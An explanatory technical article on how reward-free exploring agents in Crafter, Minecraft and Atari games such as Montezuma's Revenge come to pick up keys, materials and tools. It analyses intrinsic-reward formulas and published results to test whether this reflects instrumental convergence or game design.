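# Resource and tool acquisition by agents that explore without a task reward in Crafter, Minecraft and Atari

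## Exploring without a task reward, and the three games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a video game, the reward is usually the score. Some agents instead use an intrinsic reward, a number that the agent computes from its own experience, such as how new or unpredictable the latest screen image is. A reward-free agent has only an intrinsic reward and no task reward, so it is trained only to explore.

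In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with ladders, a rope, a deadly skull and a key, and needs the key to open a door. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents on this game without giving them the score. The agents still fetched keys and opened doors, and they found more than half of the rooms in the first level. According to Burda and colleagues, the agents did this because they needed the key to get into new rooms, where unfamiliar states earned them more reward.

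This behaviour has two possible explanations. Exploring agents may tend to gain whatever keeps more of the world within reach, such as keys, materials, tools and time alive. This would fit the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals make the same means useful, including resources and survival. Alternatively, the behaviour may result from the game's design. The designers put a locked door between the player and everything new, so any agent that gets through has picked up a key first, and the same agent might pick up nothing in a game without locks. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know exactly what the agents maximize and what the games require.

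### States, policies and returns

A state is the complete situation of a game at one moment, including where the player stands, what it carries and which doors are open. The agent usually receives only an observation, which is the picture on the screen. Burda and colleagues point out that in Montezuma's Revenge, the screen shows how many keys the player holds but not which doors it has opened. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to every available action in every state, and training changes those probabilities.

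Training changes them so as to raise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose value the later they arrive. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which presents an agent that learns reusable stretches of behaviour, puts the first key in Montezuma's Revenge at about 70 individual decisions from the start. With γ = 0.99, a reward 70 decisions away counts for about half its full value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than a thousandth, so training gives the agent almost no incentive to reach the key, even if there are large rewards behind the door.

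Researchers call the reward that comes from the game extrinsic. Many exploring agents receive both intrinsic and extrinsic reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) defines the total reward as the sum of the two, but its experiments on Super Mario Bros. use only the intrinsic part. Unlike points in a game, the intrinsic reward for the same event changes as the agent learns, so the hundredth visit to a room typically gives less reward than the first.

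### The formulas

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards and sorts them loosely into three families. Curiosity methods reward error or uncertainty in the agent's predictions, entropy methods reward going to rarely visited parts of the world, and competency methods reward reliable control over outcomes. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what follows, is in the competency family. Some methods combine elements of several families.

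State-visitation entropy is the plainest statement of the aim to go everywhere. Let p(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. Then

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where the sum runs over all states. Take a world of four rooms. An agent that splits its time equally among them has an entropy of 2 bits (with logarithms to base 2), the most that four states allow. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others has about 0.24 bits. Definitions of the shares differ a little. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, use the discount factor to give early visits more weight than late ones, whereas Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, takes the shares that the agent settles into over the long run.

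Entropy describes a whole policy, so it cannot serve directly as the reward for a single step. Hazan and colleagues instead reward each state with the slope of H with respect to p(s), which is −log p(s) − 1 and is large where p(s) is small. They add a small constant inside the logarithm because the slope is otherwise infinite for a state with no visits. Their algorithm finds a policy that does well on this reward, adds it to a mixture with the earlier policies, estimates the visits again and repeats. They prove that the mixture's entropy can get arbitrarily close to the maximum, given a good enough planner and good enough estimates of where the agent goes.

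A count bonus gets to a similar place with less machinery. The agent keeps a tally n(s) of its visits to each state and receives

r(s) = 1/√n(s),

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This is the simplest novelty bonus, a reward that is high for rarely seen states and falls as they become familiar.

The tally breaks down on Atari screens, because the same picture hardly ever comes up twice and almost every screen looks new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a pseudo-count. They fit a model that assigns each screen a probability, ρ before the agent sees the screen and ρ′ after one more look at it, and then solve for the count that would explain the change:

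n̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the model has already been trained on many similar screens, training it once more on the current screen raises that screen's probability by only a small proportion, and the pseudo-count is high. A large proportional increase gives a pseudo-count close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent received the game's score as well as the bonus, so it was not reward-free.

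Prediction-error curiosity starts from the effects of actions instead of a tally of visits. The agent learns a model of what will follow each action, and the model's error is the reward. In the version of Pathak and colleagues,

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a list of numbers (features) that describes it, φ̂(s′) is the model's forecast of that list, and η is a scaling constant. A great deal hangs on φ. Raw pixels make a poor choice: leaves moving in a breeze stay unpredictable for ever, so an agent with a reward for pixel errors could spend its whole life in front of a tree. Researchers know this trap as the noisy TV, after the thought experiment of a television that shows endless static. Pathak and colleagues therefore train φ on a different job, which is to work out from two successive states what action the agent took in between. Features that are no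 help with that job tend to drop out, and the leaves go with them.

Random network distillation, or RND, is the method behind the agents that fetched keys without the score. It takes the randomness out of the thing to predict. One neural network, f, gets random weights at the start and never changes. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the output of the first, and the reward for an observation x is the remaining error:

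r(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The output of f has no particular meaning, but it is useful because it is fixed. The same screen always has the same right answer, and the error on a screen falls as f̂ trains on similar screens. Burda and colleagues checked this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on zeros mixed with some other digit, and found that the error on new examples of that digit fell as they included more of it in training. RND therefore works as a rough visit count for pictures that never repeat exactly.

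Two further agents combine these ideas in different ways. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduced APT (active pre-training), an agent that seeks high entropy. APT turns each screen into a short list of numbers and receives a larger reward the farther that list is from its nearest neighbours in a sample of past experience. Large distances mean that the agent has rarely visited similar screens, so the average of their logarithms can stand in for entropy where counting visits is impractical.

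*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, which learns a world model, a network that can simulate the results of the agent's actions. It also trains five small networks that each predict the features of the next screen, and the reward is the variance among their predictions. Because the agent computes this reward on simulated futures, it can head for situations it expects to be new, whereas an RND agent finds out that a place is new only by getting there.

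None of these formulas includes a term for resources, and none directly measures learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) demonstrates the second point with a toy machine. At startup, the agent either inspects the machine or plays with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, but then leaves the display dark. Playing with the display produces digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from it. Yet over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the paper's version of the count bonus skips the inspection, and two standard rewards for surprise have the same effect. What a maximizing policy does therefore depends on the details of the world as well as on the formula.

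### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small, fast game similar to Minecraft and built for research. The player explores a flat map of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. Each one uses a newly generated map, so memorizing a route doesn't help. The agent's only input is a small image showing the cells around the player and, below them, an inventory of health, food, water and rest levels, materials and tools.

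Crafter has 17 actions. One does nothing, four move the player, one acts on whatever the player is facing (such as a tree, a lake, a cow or a zombie), one makes the player sleep, four place objects and six make tools. Placing an object or making a tool has no effect if the player lacks the materials.

In Crafter, food, water and rest run down over time. The player restores them by eating cows or fruit, drinking from a lake and sleeping out of reach of monsters. Health begins to drop once any of the three hits zero. Zombies and skeletons also reduce health, lava kills the player, and the episode ends when health reaches zero. Hafner made survival demanding because players in earlier test games could often survive by doing nothing, which allowed degenerate solutions to intrinsic rewards.

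The technology tree, the order in which materials and tools depend on one another, runs from wood to diamond. The player can collect wood from trees with bare hands and use it to make a table. Beside the table, the player can use more wood to make a wood pickaxe, which can mine stone and coal. Wood and stone make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron. Stone also makes a furnace. Near a table and a furnace, the player can turn wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine diamond. Each pickaxe is a gate item, meaning that some states can't be reached without it, like the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

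Crafter records 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling or waking up after a sleep to collecting a diamond. In the ordinary version of the benchmark the agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for every health point that it regains or loses. A second version removes this reward and leaves the agent with whatever intrinsic reward its builders chose. Both use the same yardstick. For each achievement i, the success rate sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once, and the Crafter score combines the 22 rates:

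S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1.

The score is a geometric mean, with a shift of 1 so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero. It favours breadth, since going from diamonds in 0% of episodes to diamonds in 1% adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum, while going from wood in 90% of episodes to wood in 95% adds only about 0.05. An agent that unlocked six achievements in every episode and the other sixteen never would score about 2.5%. The rates cover the whole training run of one million steps, not just the end, which suits reward-free agents because they may do something for a while and then stop as the novelty wears off.

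Keller and colleagues use a faster rewrite of the game called Craftax Classic.

### Minecraft

Crafter imitates Minecraft, which is three-dimensional and far larger. Minecraft's terrain is also random, and the player can dig up and rebuild most of it. Its technology tree follows the same order, from wood to stone to iron to diamond, but has more steps in between. The player must turn logs into planks and planks into sticks, and must smelt iron ore into ingots before making an iron pickaxe. The tree also continues past the point where Crafter's ends. With a diamond pickaxe, the player can mine obsidian and use it to build the frame of a portal to another realm, which has its own materials.

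In 2021 Hafner judged Minecraft too complex for the methods available then and saw no agreed way to measure an agent's success in it. DreamerV3, the world-model agent on which Keller and colleagues built their comparison, has since learned complex behaviour in Minecraft, though with a task reward.

### Atari

The standard Atari collection holds more than fifty games from the 1970s and 1980s. Their levels are fixed, unlike the maps in Crafter and Minecraft. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the rooms, keys and traps are always in the same places. The games are also nearly deterministic, so an agent can come close to memorizing a winning sequence of actions, as Hafner notes. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random moments. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has several lives and starts again from the first room after losing them all.

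The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. Two of the doors block the way to the end of the level, so a player who uses keys on the first doors it meets cannot finish. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, passing the level takes at least three of the four keys and a visit to at least 15 rooms. The level also contains gems to collect, a sword for killing enemies and a torch that lights the dark rooms. The game awards points directly for some of these actions. In the first room, a player gets 100 points for taking the key and 300 for opening the door, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

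### What the researchers record and the agent does not receive

A reward-free agent gets none of these points or achievements as reward, but the software logs them, and researchers read the log to see what the agent did. Burda and colleagues plotted points and rooms for agents whose training used neither. Crafter can also report exact inventory counts, the player's coordinates and a map of the terrain, but Hafner forbids the agent to use any of this information. Keller and colleagues do train a separate controller on the task reward for later tests, but they block that training from changing the world model or the exploration policy, so the task reward doesn't affect what the agent collects while exploring.

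Even when the score is withheld, the game can still give the agent hints about what its designers intended. Montezuma's Revenge displays the player's keys and Crafter displays the player's inventory, so picking something up changes the image from which the agent computes its intrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues also cite an argument that an agent whose intrinsic return stops at "game over" can get hints about the task from where the game ends.

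## Why a reward for new states pays for keys, tools and materials

Because the picture includes the inventory, the agent can get exploration reward just for holding an item. Once it carries a stone, even a familiar field produces a picture it has never seen, so the field counts as new again. A gate item also leads to reward by letting the agent into places it could not reach before.

Many items, including keys in Montezuma's Revenge and wood in Crafter, can lead to a reward for new states both because picking them up creates a new state and because they help the agent reach new places. Watching an agent pick up such an item does not show which effect the reward came from. Only the second effect would support the idea that exploring agents gain resources because of what the resources make possible.

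### A key and a pile of pebbles

In a simple example, an agent explores a world of 16 cells. Four are open and twelve are behind a locked door. One of the open cells contains a key. The door opens only if the agent has the key, and the agent cannot lose the key once it has picked it up. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether the agent has the key.

An agent that leaves the key alone can be in only four states. Its state-visitation entropy is highest when it divides its time equally among them, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent that takes the key can be in the same four states before it picks up the key and in 16 more while it holds the key, one for each cell. That makes 20 states and an entropy of at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

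In a world with four open cells and no door, the only item is a pile of pebbles in one cell that never runs out. The agent can carry up to four pebbles, which have no use. It can be in any of the four cells with zero to four pebbles, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 states, and the maximum is again 4.32 bits. By this measure, the pebbles therefore score the same as the key. A count bonus does not separate them either, because the key and the pebbles each add 16 states, and each new state gives a reward of 1 on the first visit.

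If the reward ignores the inventory and counts only cells, the key still raises the number of cells the agent can reach from four to sixteen, or from 2 bits to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The pebbles no longer add anything, because the agent can still reach only four cells, or 2 bits.

| Maximum entropy | Agent leaves the item | Agent takes it, inventory counted | Agent takes it, inventory hidden from the reward |
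|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 bits | 4.32 bits | 4 bits |
| Pebbles | 2 bits | 4.32 bits | 2 bits |

Hiding the inventory reduces the key's value by only 0.32 bits, because most of that value comes from the locked cells. It removes all 2.32 bits of the pebbles' value.

Real agents can fall anywhere between these cases. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write the general count bonus with φ(s) in place of s, where φ extracts the features to be counted. If φ gives only the agent's position, the pebbles add nothing to the bonus. If φ is the whole screen, they can add a lot. The choice of φ changes what agents achieve in experiments.

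Camera movement, like pebbles, can produce uninformative variety. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) gives the example of an agent that raises the entropy of its observations by turning its camera in every direction. Viteri and colleagues prove a related result for a world of three states, in which one action would reveal how the world works. Every policy that maximizes the worst-case state-visitation entropy avoids that action, goes to an uninformative state picked at random and stays there.

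All the figures in the table are upper bounds, since they assume that the agent can visit every state equally often. It usually cannot, because fetching the key takes time, some cells lie on the way to others, and an agent that cannot put pebbles down cannot go back to carrying fewer in the same episode.

The key is worth taking even when the agent falls far short of the bound. Suppose the inventory counts as part of the state, and the agent spends 90% of its time evenly over the four keyless states and 10% evenly over the sixteen others. Its entropy is about 2.67 bits. If it spends only 1% of its time in those sixteen, its entropy is still about 2.10 bits, more than the 2 bits it could get without the key. A small share of time adds this much because entropy rises most steeply for states that the agent rarely visits.

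The key fits the maximum occupancy principle, which Kiefer (2025) describes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. Under this principle, rewarding states are a means to further exploration, whereas curiosity is normally considered a means to reward. The mathematics doesn't limit this exploration to places, so an agent that collects pebbles also follows the principle, as long as its states include the pebbles.

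### How training finds the item

The bounds describe an agent that already knows the environment. An untrained agent does not know that the key opens anything, and it cannot learn this from the reward in advance. *Exploring Unknown States with Action Balance* (2020) points out that an agent receives a bonus computed from the next state only after reaching that state. The bonus can bring the agent back to a new place, but it has little effect on the first arrival, which depends on chance. Plan2Explore is a partial exception, because its simulated futures may include outcomes the agent has never encountered.

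Even when an agent happens to pick up an object, the immediate reward may be small. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) calculated the reward for each action in a small grid with a key and a door, using randomly collected experience. When the reward depended only on how often the agent had been in each state, going to the corners gave a higher reward than picking up the key. *RIDE* (2020) reports a similar result for RND in a maze with boxes, keys and locked doors, where handling objects often gave a smaller reward than moving around. However, the RND reward did spike at the torch in Montezuma's Revenge.

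What usually has to make the key pay, then, is the reward that comes later. Training connects the two through a value function, an estimate of the return that the agent can expect from each state. The estimate for a state s moves towards

r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the current estimate for that next state. After the agent first gets through the door, the estimate for the cell just outside goes up. On later trips, the estimate for the cell before that goes up, and so on back to the moment of picking up the key. Many algorithms pass credit back over several steps at once, which speeds this up.

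Suppose the first locked cell is worth 5 in future exploration rewards and γ = 0.9. An agent holding the key three moves from that cell has a value of 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.6, ignoring small rewards along the way. An agent that wanders forever among familiar open cells and gets 0.1 per step has a value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Training will therefore make the agent more likely to pick up the key, even if doing so gives no immediate reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term deep exploration for choosing actions because of chances to learn that arise only several steps later.

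The value function needs to distinguish an agent with the key from one without it, or it will assign the same value to both at the door. The reward can still ignore the inventory and count only cells, while the policy and the value function receive the full observation.

### Why each further prerequisite makes discovery rarer

A key that lies in plain sight asks for little luck. A tool at the end of a chain asks for much more, and *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a simple model to show how much. The agent starts at one end of a chain of N states and has two actions in each. One of them moves it forward and the other ends the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the far end with probability

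p = 2^−(N−1).

With 11 states, that is one episode in 1,024. With 21 states, it is about one in a million.

A novelty bonus helps because it lets the agent learn the chain one link at a time. The agent discovers the second state by luck in half of its episodes, and the bonus then trains it to go there every time. From there it needs luck only for the third state. If training worked perfectly after each discovery, ten links would take about 20 tries instead of about 1,024. In practice the training also takes many episodes. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested a harder version, a lock with random effects and, in one variant, misleading rewards. At 20 levels, random actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the reward. An agent with both an RND bonus and a task reward did reasonably well given enough episodes.

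Mistakes do less harm in Crafter than in these chains, because a wrong action there usually wastes time without ending the episode. But the player starts each episode with an empty inventory, so obtaining an item late in the technology tree requires completing all its prerequisites within one episode.

In the modified Crafter of *HERAKLES* (2025), a table takes two pieces of wood and a wood pickaxe takes one more. Collecting the first stone therefore takes at least six successful interactions: three to collect wood, one to place the table, one to make the pickaxe and one to mine the stone. The agent also has to walk to the trees and the stone and stay alive.

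An agent reaches later steps less often than early ones, even after it has learned the early ones. If it completes each learned step 90% of the time, it completes five in a row in 59% of episodes and ten in 35%. Some failures come from the random actions that the agent needs to find anything new. The problem is worse for materials than for keys, because an agent that uses wood on a second table may have none left for the pickaxe.

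The pebble effect is useful here. If the reward counts the inventory, the agent is rewarded for the first, second and third pieces of wood, and again for the pickaxe. These small rewards lead it towards the stone, even though collecting wood opens no new place, so an agent that gathers wood only to change its inventory may still end up with a pickaxe. If the reward counts only positions, none of these steps is rewarded directly, and the agent has to complete most of the sequence by luck before it can tunnel into a cell that was solid rock. Hiding the inventory therefore removes the incentive to collect pebbles, but it can also make an item that opens new areas much harder to find.

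### When the novelty wears off

With the 1/√n bonus, an agent receives a reward of 1 on its first visit to a state and 0.01 on its ten-thousandth. The rewards of RND and prediction-error curiosity fade in much the same way. Burda and colleagues saw this effect in Montezuma's Revenge, where their reward-free agents scored best when they interacted with objects, but their scores did not stay high. They explain that an agent has no incentive to repeat such interactions once they are familiar.

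The incentive to fetch a key can outlast the key's novelty. *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (2024) describes an algorithm that explores the states of computer systems with a visit-based bonus as its only reward. It values each path by the least-visited state that the path can reach, however often the agent has been through the states in between, so a path's value approaches zero only when nothing new is left along it. In the same way, an agent with a novelty bonus may fetch a familiar key for as long as it still finds new rooms behind the door.

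The reward behind a door can add to the value of picking up the key only if the agent has already been through the door, or if its networks predict that reward from similar situations. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) says that once a state is no longer novel, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it could lead to more learning. If the agent picks up the key a thousand times before it tries the door, the bonus for picking it up may be nearly gone before the reward behind the door can replace it. The paper notes that designers have to tune the speed of learning carefully against the speed at which the reward vanishes.

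Once the agent has visited each of the 20 states in the key world 10,000 times, every state gives a reward of 0.01, and the agent gets as much reward by circling in the open cells as by fetching the key. The incentive disappears more because the rewards are equal than because they are small. Burda and colleagues rescale their intrinsic reward during training to keep its size steady, but multiplying every state's reward by the same number leaves the rewards equal, so the agent still has no reason to fetch the key. Parisi and colleagues observe that any policy is optimal in the limit, where all the rewards are zero.

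The preference can also switch back before that limit. If the agent now spends 40,000 steps in the four keyless states, each of them has 20,000 visits and gives a reward of about 0.007, while the key-holding states still give 0.01. Fetching the key then brings more reward until the key-holding states have been visited as often. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) describes such oscillations in agents that seek prediction errors. It argues that the policies these agents go through in training, averaged together, roughly maximize state-visitation entropy, but that the latest policy alone need not explore well. An agent can therefore use keys often during training and still end up with a final policy that doesn't use them.

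### Why entropy can require the key in every episode

Maximizing the entropy of a fixed visitation distribution gives a different incentive. Hazan and colleagues define their objective on d_π, the distribution of states that a policy π produces when it runs from the start, so the states that earlier policies visited do not affect the score. In the key world, a policy that never takes the key scores at most 2 bits, even if the agent has already taken the key a million times.

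How often the best policy fetches the key depends on the length of the episode. To reach the maximum entropy of 4.32 bits, the agent must spend 16/20, or 80%, of its time in key-holding states. If an episode has 20 equally weighted steps and getting the key takes at least four, the agent can hold the key for at most 16 steps, so it must fetch the key as fast as possible in every episode to reach 80%. If it skipped the key in half of its episodes, it would hold it at most 40% of the time, and its entropy would be at most about 3.77 bits. With episodes of 1,000 steps, fetching the key in about four episodes out of five would be enough.

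The reward in Hazan and colleagues' algorithm also changes from round to round, but only to reach a fixed target. If the current mixture of policies visits the states where the agent holds the key too rarely, the reward for those states rises in the next round. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and keeps to it, so some policies can ignore the key while others fetch it, provided the mixture as a whole spends the right share of time in each state.

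In practice, agents that try to maximize entropy only approximate this ideal. For example, APT's sample of past experience can include visits by earlier policies, so the agent's incentive to take an item may weaken as similar screens accumulate, even though it would not under the exact objective.

Resetting novelty in each episode also keeps an item worth taking. In the simplest case, the bonus in E3B (Henaff and colleagues) is 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. The first time the agent picks up the key in an episode, it therefore earns the same bonus as it did at the start of training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked a lifelong and an episodic bonus in one agent that also had a task reward. The lifelong bonus started high, dropped quickly and kept falling, whereas the episodic bonus rose again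 once the agent's features had settled.

Rewarding episodic novelty still does not maximize entropy, as Parisi and colleagues show with a world of four states. From A, the agent can go to B, and then move between B and C for the rest of the episode, or go to D, where it must stay. The bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. Four steps through B and C earn 1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 3.41, and four steps in D earn 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.5 = 2.78, so the agent learns to go to B every time. A policy that maximizes entropy would go to D in some episodes. If B and D stood for two tools, and the agent had time for only one per episode, the bonus would make it always take the tool that leads to more states. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by resetting the counts at random moments, so the agent often begins an episode with counts left from earlier ones.

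Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent without counting visits. Their agent, C-TeC, learns which later states tend to follow from each state and action, and gets a high reward where those later states are hard to predict. They say this reward does not fall to zero as the agent visits more of the world, and that it favours states that can lead to many different futures. Holding a key could then earn reward directly, because more futures are possible with the key than without it.

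## Keys, doors and rooms in Atari games

The first room of Montezuma's Revenge is a good place to look for these incentives because reaching the key requires a long detour. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb one more ladder to the key. The player must then go back and open one of two doors. Bellemare and colleagues describe no other way out, so any agent that has seen a second room has picked up a key and used it at least once.

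According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random finds this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Most of their runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, spread over 128 copies of the game. That is about 490 million decisions, because the agent chooses an action once every four frames. In a run of that length, a random agent would pick up the key roughly a thousand times and leave the room roughly a hundred times. An agent can therefore make its first few pick-ups by luck, so the important question is whether it then learns to fetch the key regularly.

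### Agents trained without the score

Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND reward alone, using several settings. The agents found the most rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 and a return that continued past "game over". One of the five runs with these settings found 21 of the level's 24 rooms, and four reached a best score of 6,700 points. The average human player scores 4,753.

Keys probably account for only a small part of those points. At the first room's prices of 100 points for a key and 300 for a door, four keys and the four doors they open come to 1,600, so most of the 6,700 must have come from other sources, such as gems and enemies. The number of rooms is also weak evidence of key use. In one episode that Burda and colleagues chart, an RND agent passed through 17 rooms and opened only two doors. The room count is cumulative over training, so an agent credited with 21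 rooms may have visited far fewer in any single episode.

The charted episode also shows which events earn the RND reward directly. The chart matches 16 of the reward's peaks to events: eight narrow escapes from enemies, four lost lives, three difficult obstacles and two objects that the agent picked up (one peak has two causes). The largest peak came from the torch, which the agent had never picked up before. Objects it had already handled many times gave much less reward. This fits the idea that a key is worth fetching mainly for the rooms behind the door, at least once the key is familiar.

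In the reward-free runs, the score per episode did not stay high, which Burda and colleagues attribute to fading novelty. The room count does not show this decline because it includes every room the agent has ever found. These agents took keys while keys led to something new, but did not develop a lasting habit of taking them.

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, used a different intrinsic reward and found more rooms. Their agent forecasts the features of the next eight screens from what it has seen so far and the actions it takes. The features come from a slowly updated copy of the agent's own network, so they change as it learns, whereas RND's random features are fixed. The forecasting error ℓ becomes a reward through

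r = max(ℓ/σ − μ, 0),

where σ is a running estimate of how much the errors vary and μ is the running average of ℓ/σ. Errors below the average earn nothing, so the agent concentrates on whatever it predicts worst and gets to the rest later. Once it can predict a key pick-up well, the pick-up itself earns exactly zero, and only surprises further on can make the key worth fetching.

In three runs without the score, this agent found more than 20 rooms on average, compared with 17 for the best published RND result. It did so even though its return stopped at "game over", which tends to make exploring agents more cautious.

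Guo and colleagues also recorded the scores of reward-free agents in ten Atari games that are hard to explore. The table shows each agent's highest average score at any point in training. "Curiosity" is the prediction-error method of Pathak and colleagues. The last column shows the BYOL-Explore agent's scores when it also received the game's reward.

| Game | Average human | BYOL-Explore, no score | RND, no score | Curiosity, no score | BYOL-Explore, with score |
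|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 | 124,524 |
| Freeway | 30 | 13 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 955 | 1,040 | 17,015 |
| H.E.R.O. | 30,826 | 22,079 | 16,964 | 2,567 | 153,124 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,147 | 2,306 | 3 | 13,518 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 1,499 | −84 | −8 | 25,176 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,496 | 4,309 | 469 | 33,131 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 | 358,270 |
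| Solaris | 12,327 | 4,298 | 2,897 | 2,852 | 11,060 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 400 | 158 | 1,980 |

The Montezuma's Revenge row is the most relevant to keys. All three agents faced the same locked doors without the score as a reward, but their results range from above the human average to almost zero. The curiosity agent's 3 points (2.68 before rounding) amount to about one first-room key in every 37 episodes. A locked door is therefore not enough to make every exploring agent fetch the key. The intrinsic reward must also lead the agent to the key, which the curiosity agent's reward hardly ever did.

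These are peak scores, so they don't show whether the agents later stopped doing what earned them. Most of the other rows also reveal little about collecting items. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and has nothing to pick up. Guo and colleagues use the score only as a rough proxy for interesting behaviour, because counting rooms or objects in each game would require detailed knowledge of its design.

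Pitfall! is more relevant, because it awards points only for treasures, and treasures don't open anything. BYOL-Explore was the only one of the three reward-free agents with a positive score in Pitfall!. But the player collects a treasure by touching it, so an agent that keeps running towards new screens will collect some by accident. The score does not show whether the treasure attracted the agent or was in its way.

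### Agents that also received the score

Many of the well-known results in Montezuma's Revenge come from agents that were trained on the score. One such agent, from Bellemare and colleagues, also received a count-based exploration bonus. After 50 million frames it had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had seen two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Since both agents were trained on the score, the comparison measures the effect of adding the bonus to the score reward. The experiment did not test how far an agent would get with the bonus alone.

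Sasikumar trained a similar agent, which counts how often it has seen particular features of the screen, and it visited 14 rooms. In one room in his logs, the game's points and the novelty reward favored different directions. The agent found points at a dead end and kept getting stuck there for several episodes, while the novelty value of the opposite side slowly rose. Eventually the agent went that way and explored further.

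When the game score was added to the exploration reward, the best RND agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22 rooms. One long run found all 24, finished the first level once and reached 17,500 points. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score helps to preserve useful behaviour, which would explain why these agents keep collecting things that are no longer novel. An agent trained on both rewards is therefore weak evidence of how long an agent would keep fetching keys with the exploration reward alone.

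Newer work has made exploration in this game faster. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces an agent that monitors how much its predictions are improving, which makes it less likely to get stuck watching endless static. It began to do reasonably well within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares its method with Go-Explore, which stores states it has reached and returns to them to explore further. TopoExplore gives extra weight to visited rooms that surround an unvisited one. It led by a median of two rooms after one million frames, but the lead had faded by two million. Scores and room counts don't show how often an agent took a key, so these results add little to the evidence from the reward-free runs of 2018 and 2022.

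*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* describes Wayfarer, an agent that uses the game score to learn when to use its skills but learns the skills themselves only from intrinsic rewards. Each skill earns reward for raising or lowering one slowly changing feature of the game. In Private Eye, a detective game, one skill led the player to a gun that is important to the case. It could do this after 6% of training, although getting the gun takes about 600 correct decisions in a row.

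The reward for this skill is for movement along the feature that changes most slowly, not for finding guns or even for novelty. The agent may reach the gun only because it lies far along that route. The result is not fully reward-free, because a network trained on the score helped choose the actions that produced the skill's training data. Still, it shows that an agent can reach a distant, useful item under a reward that only encourages it to travel far.

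### Spending a key and saving one

The evidence so far concerns picking items up, but the first level of Montezuma's Revenge also requires the player to keep them. The level has four single-use keys and six doors, two of which block the way to the final room. The player must reach those two doors with two keys, which means leaving two of the four easier doors shut. Leaving the first room also takes a key, so the player can choose where to use only one of the four.

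Burda and colleagues found that their RND agent rarely saved the keys it needed, even when it also received the game's reward. Opening one of the easier doors earns a reward immediately, and the exploration reward for saving a key was too small to make up for missing it. They conclude that RND is good enough for local exploration, such as finding out what happens if the agent touches an object, but not for coordinating decisions over a long stretch of play.

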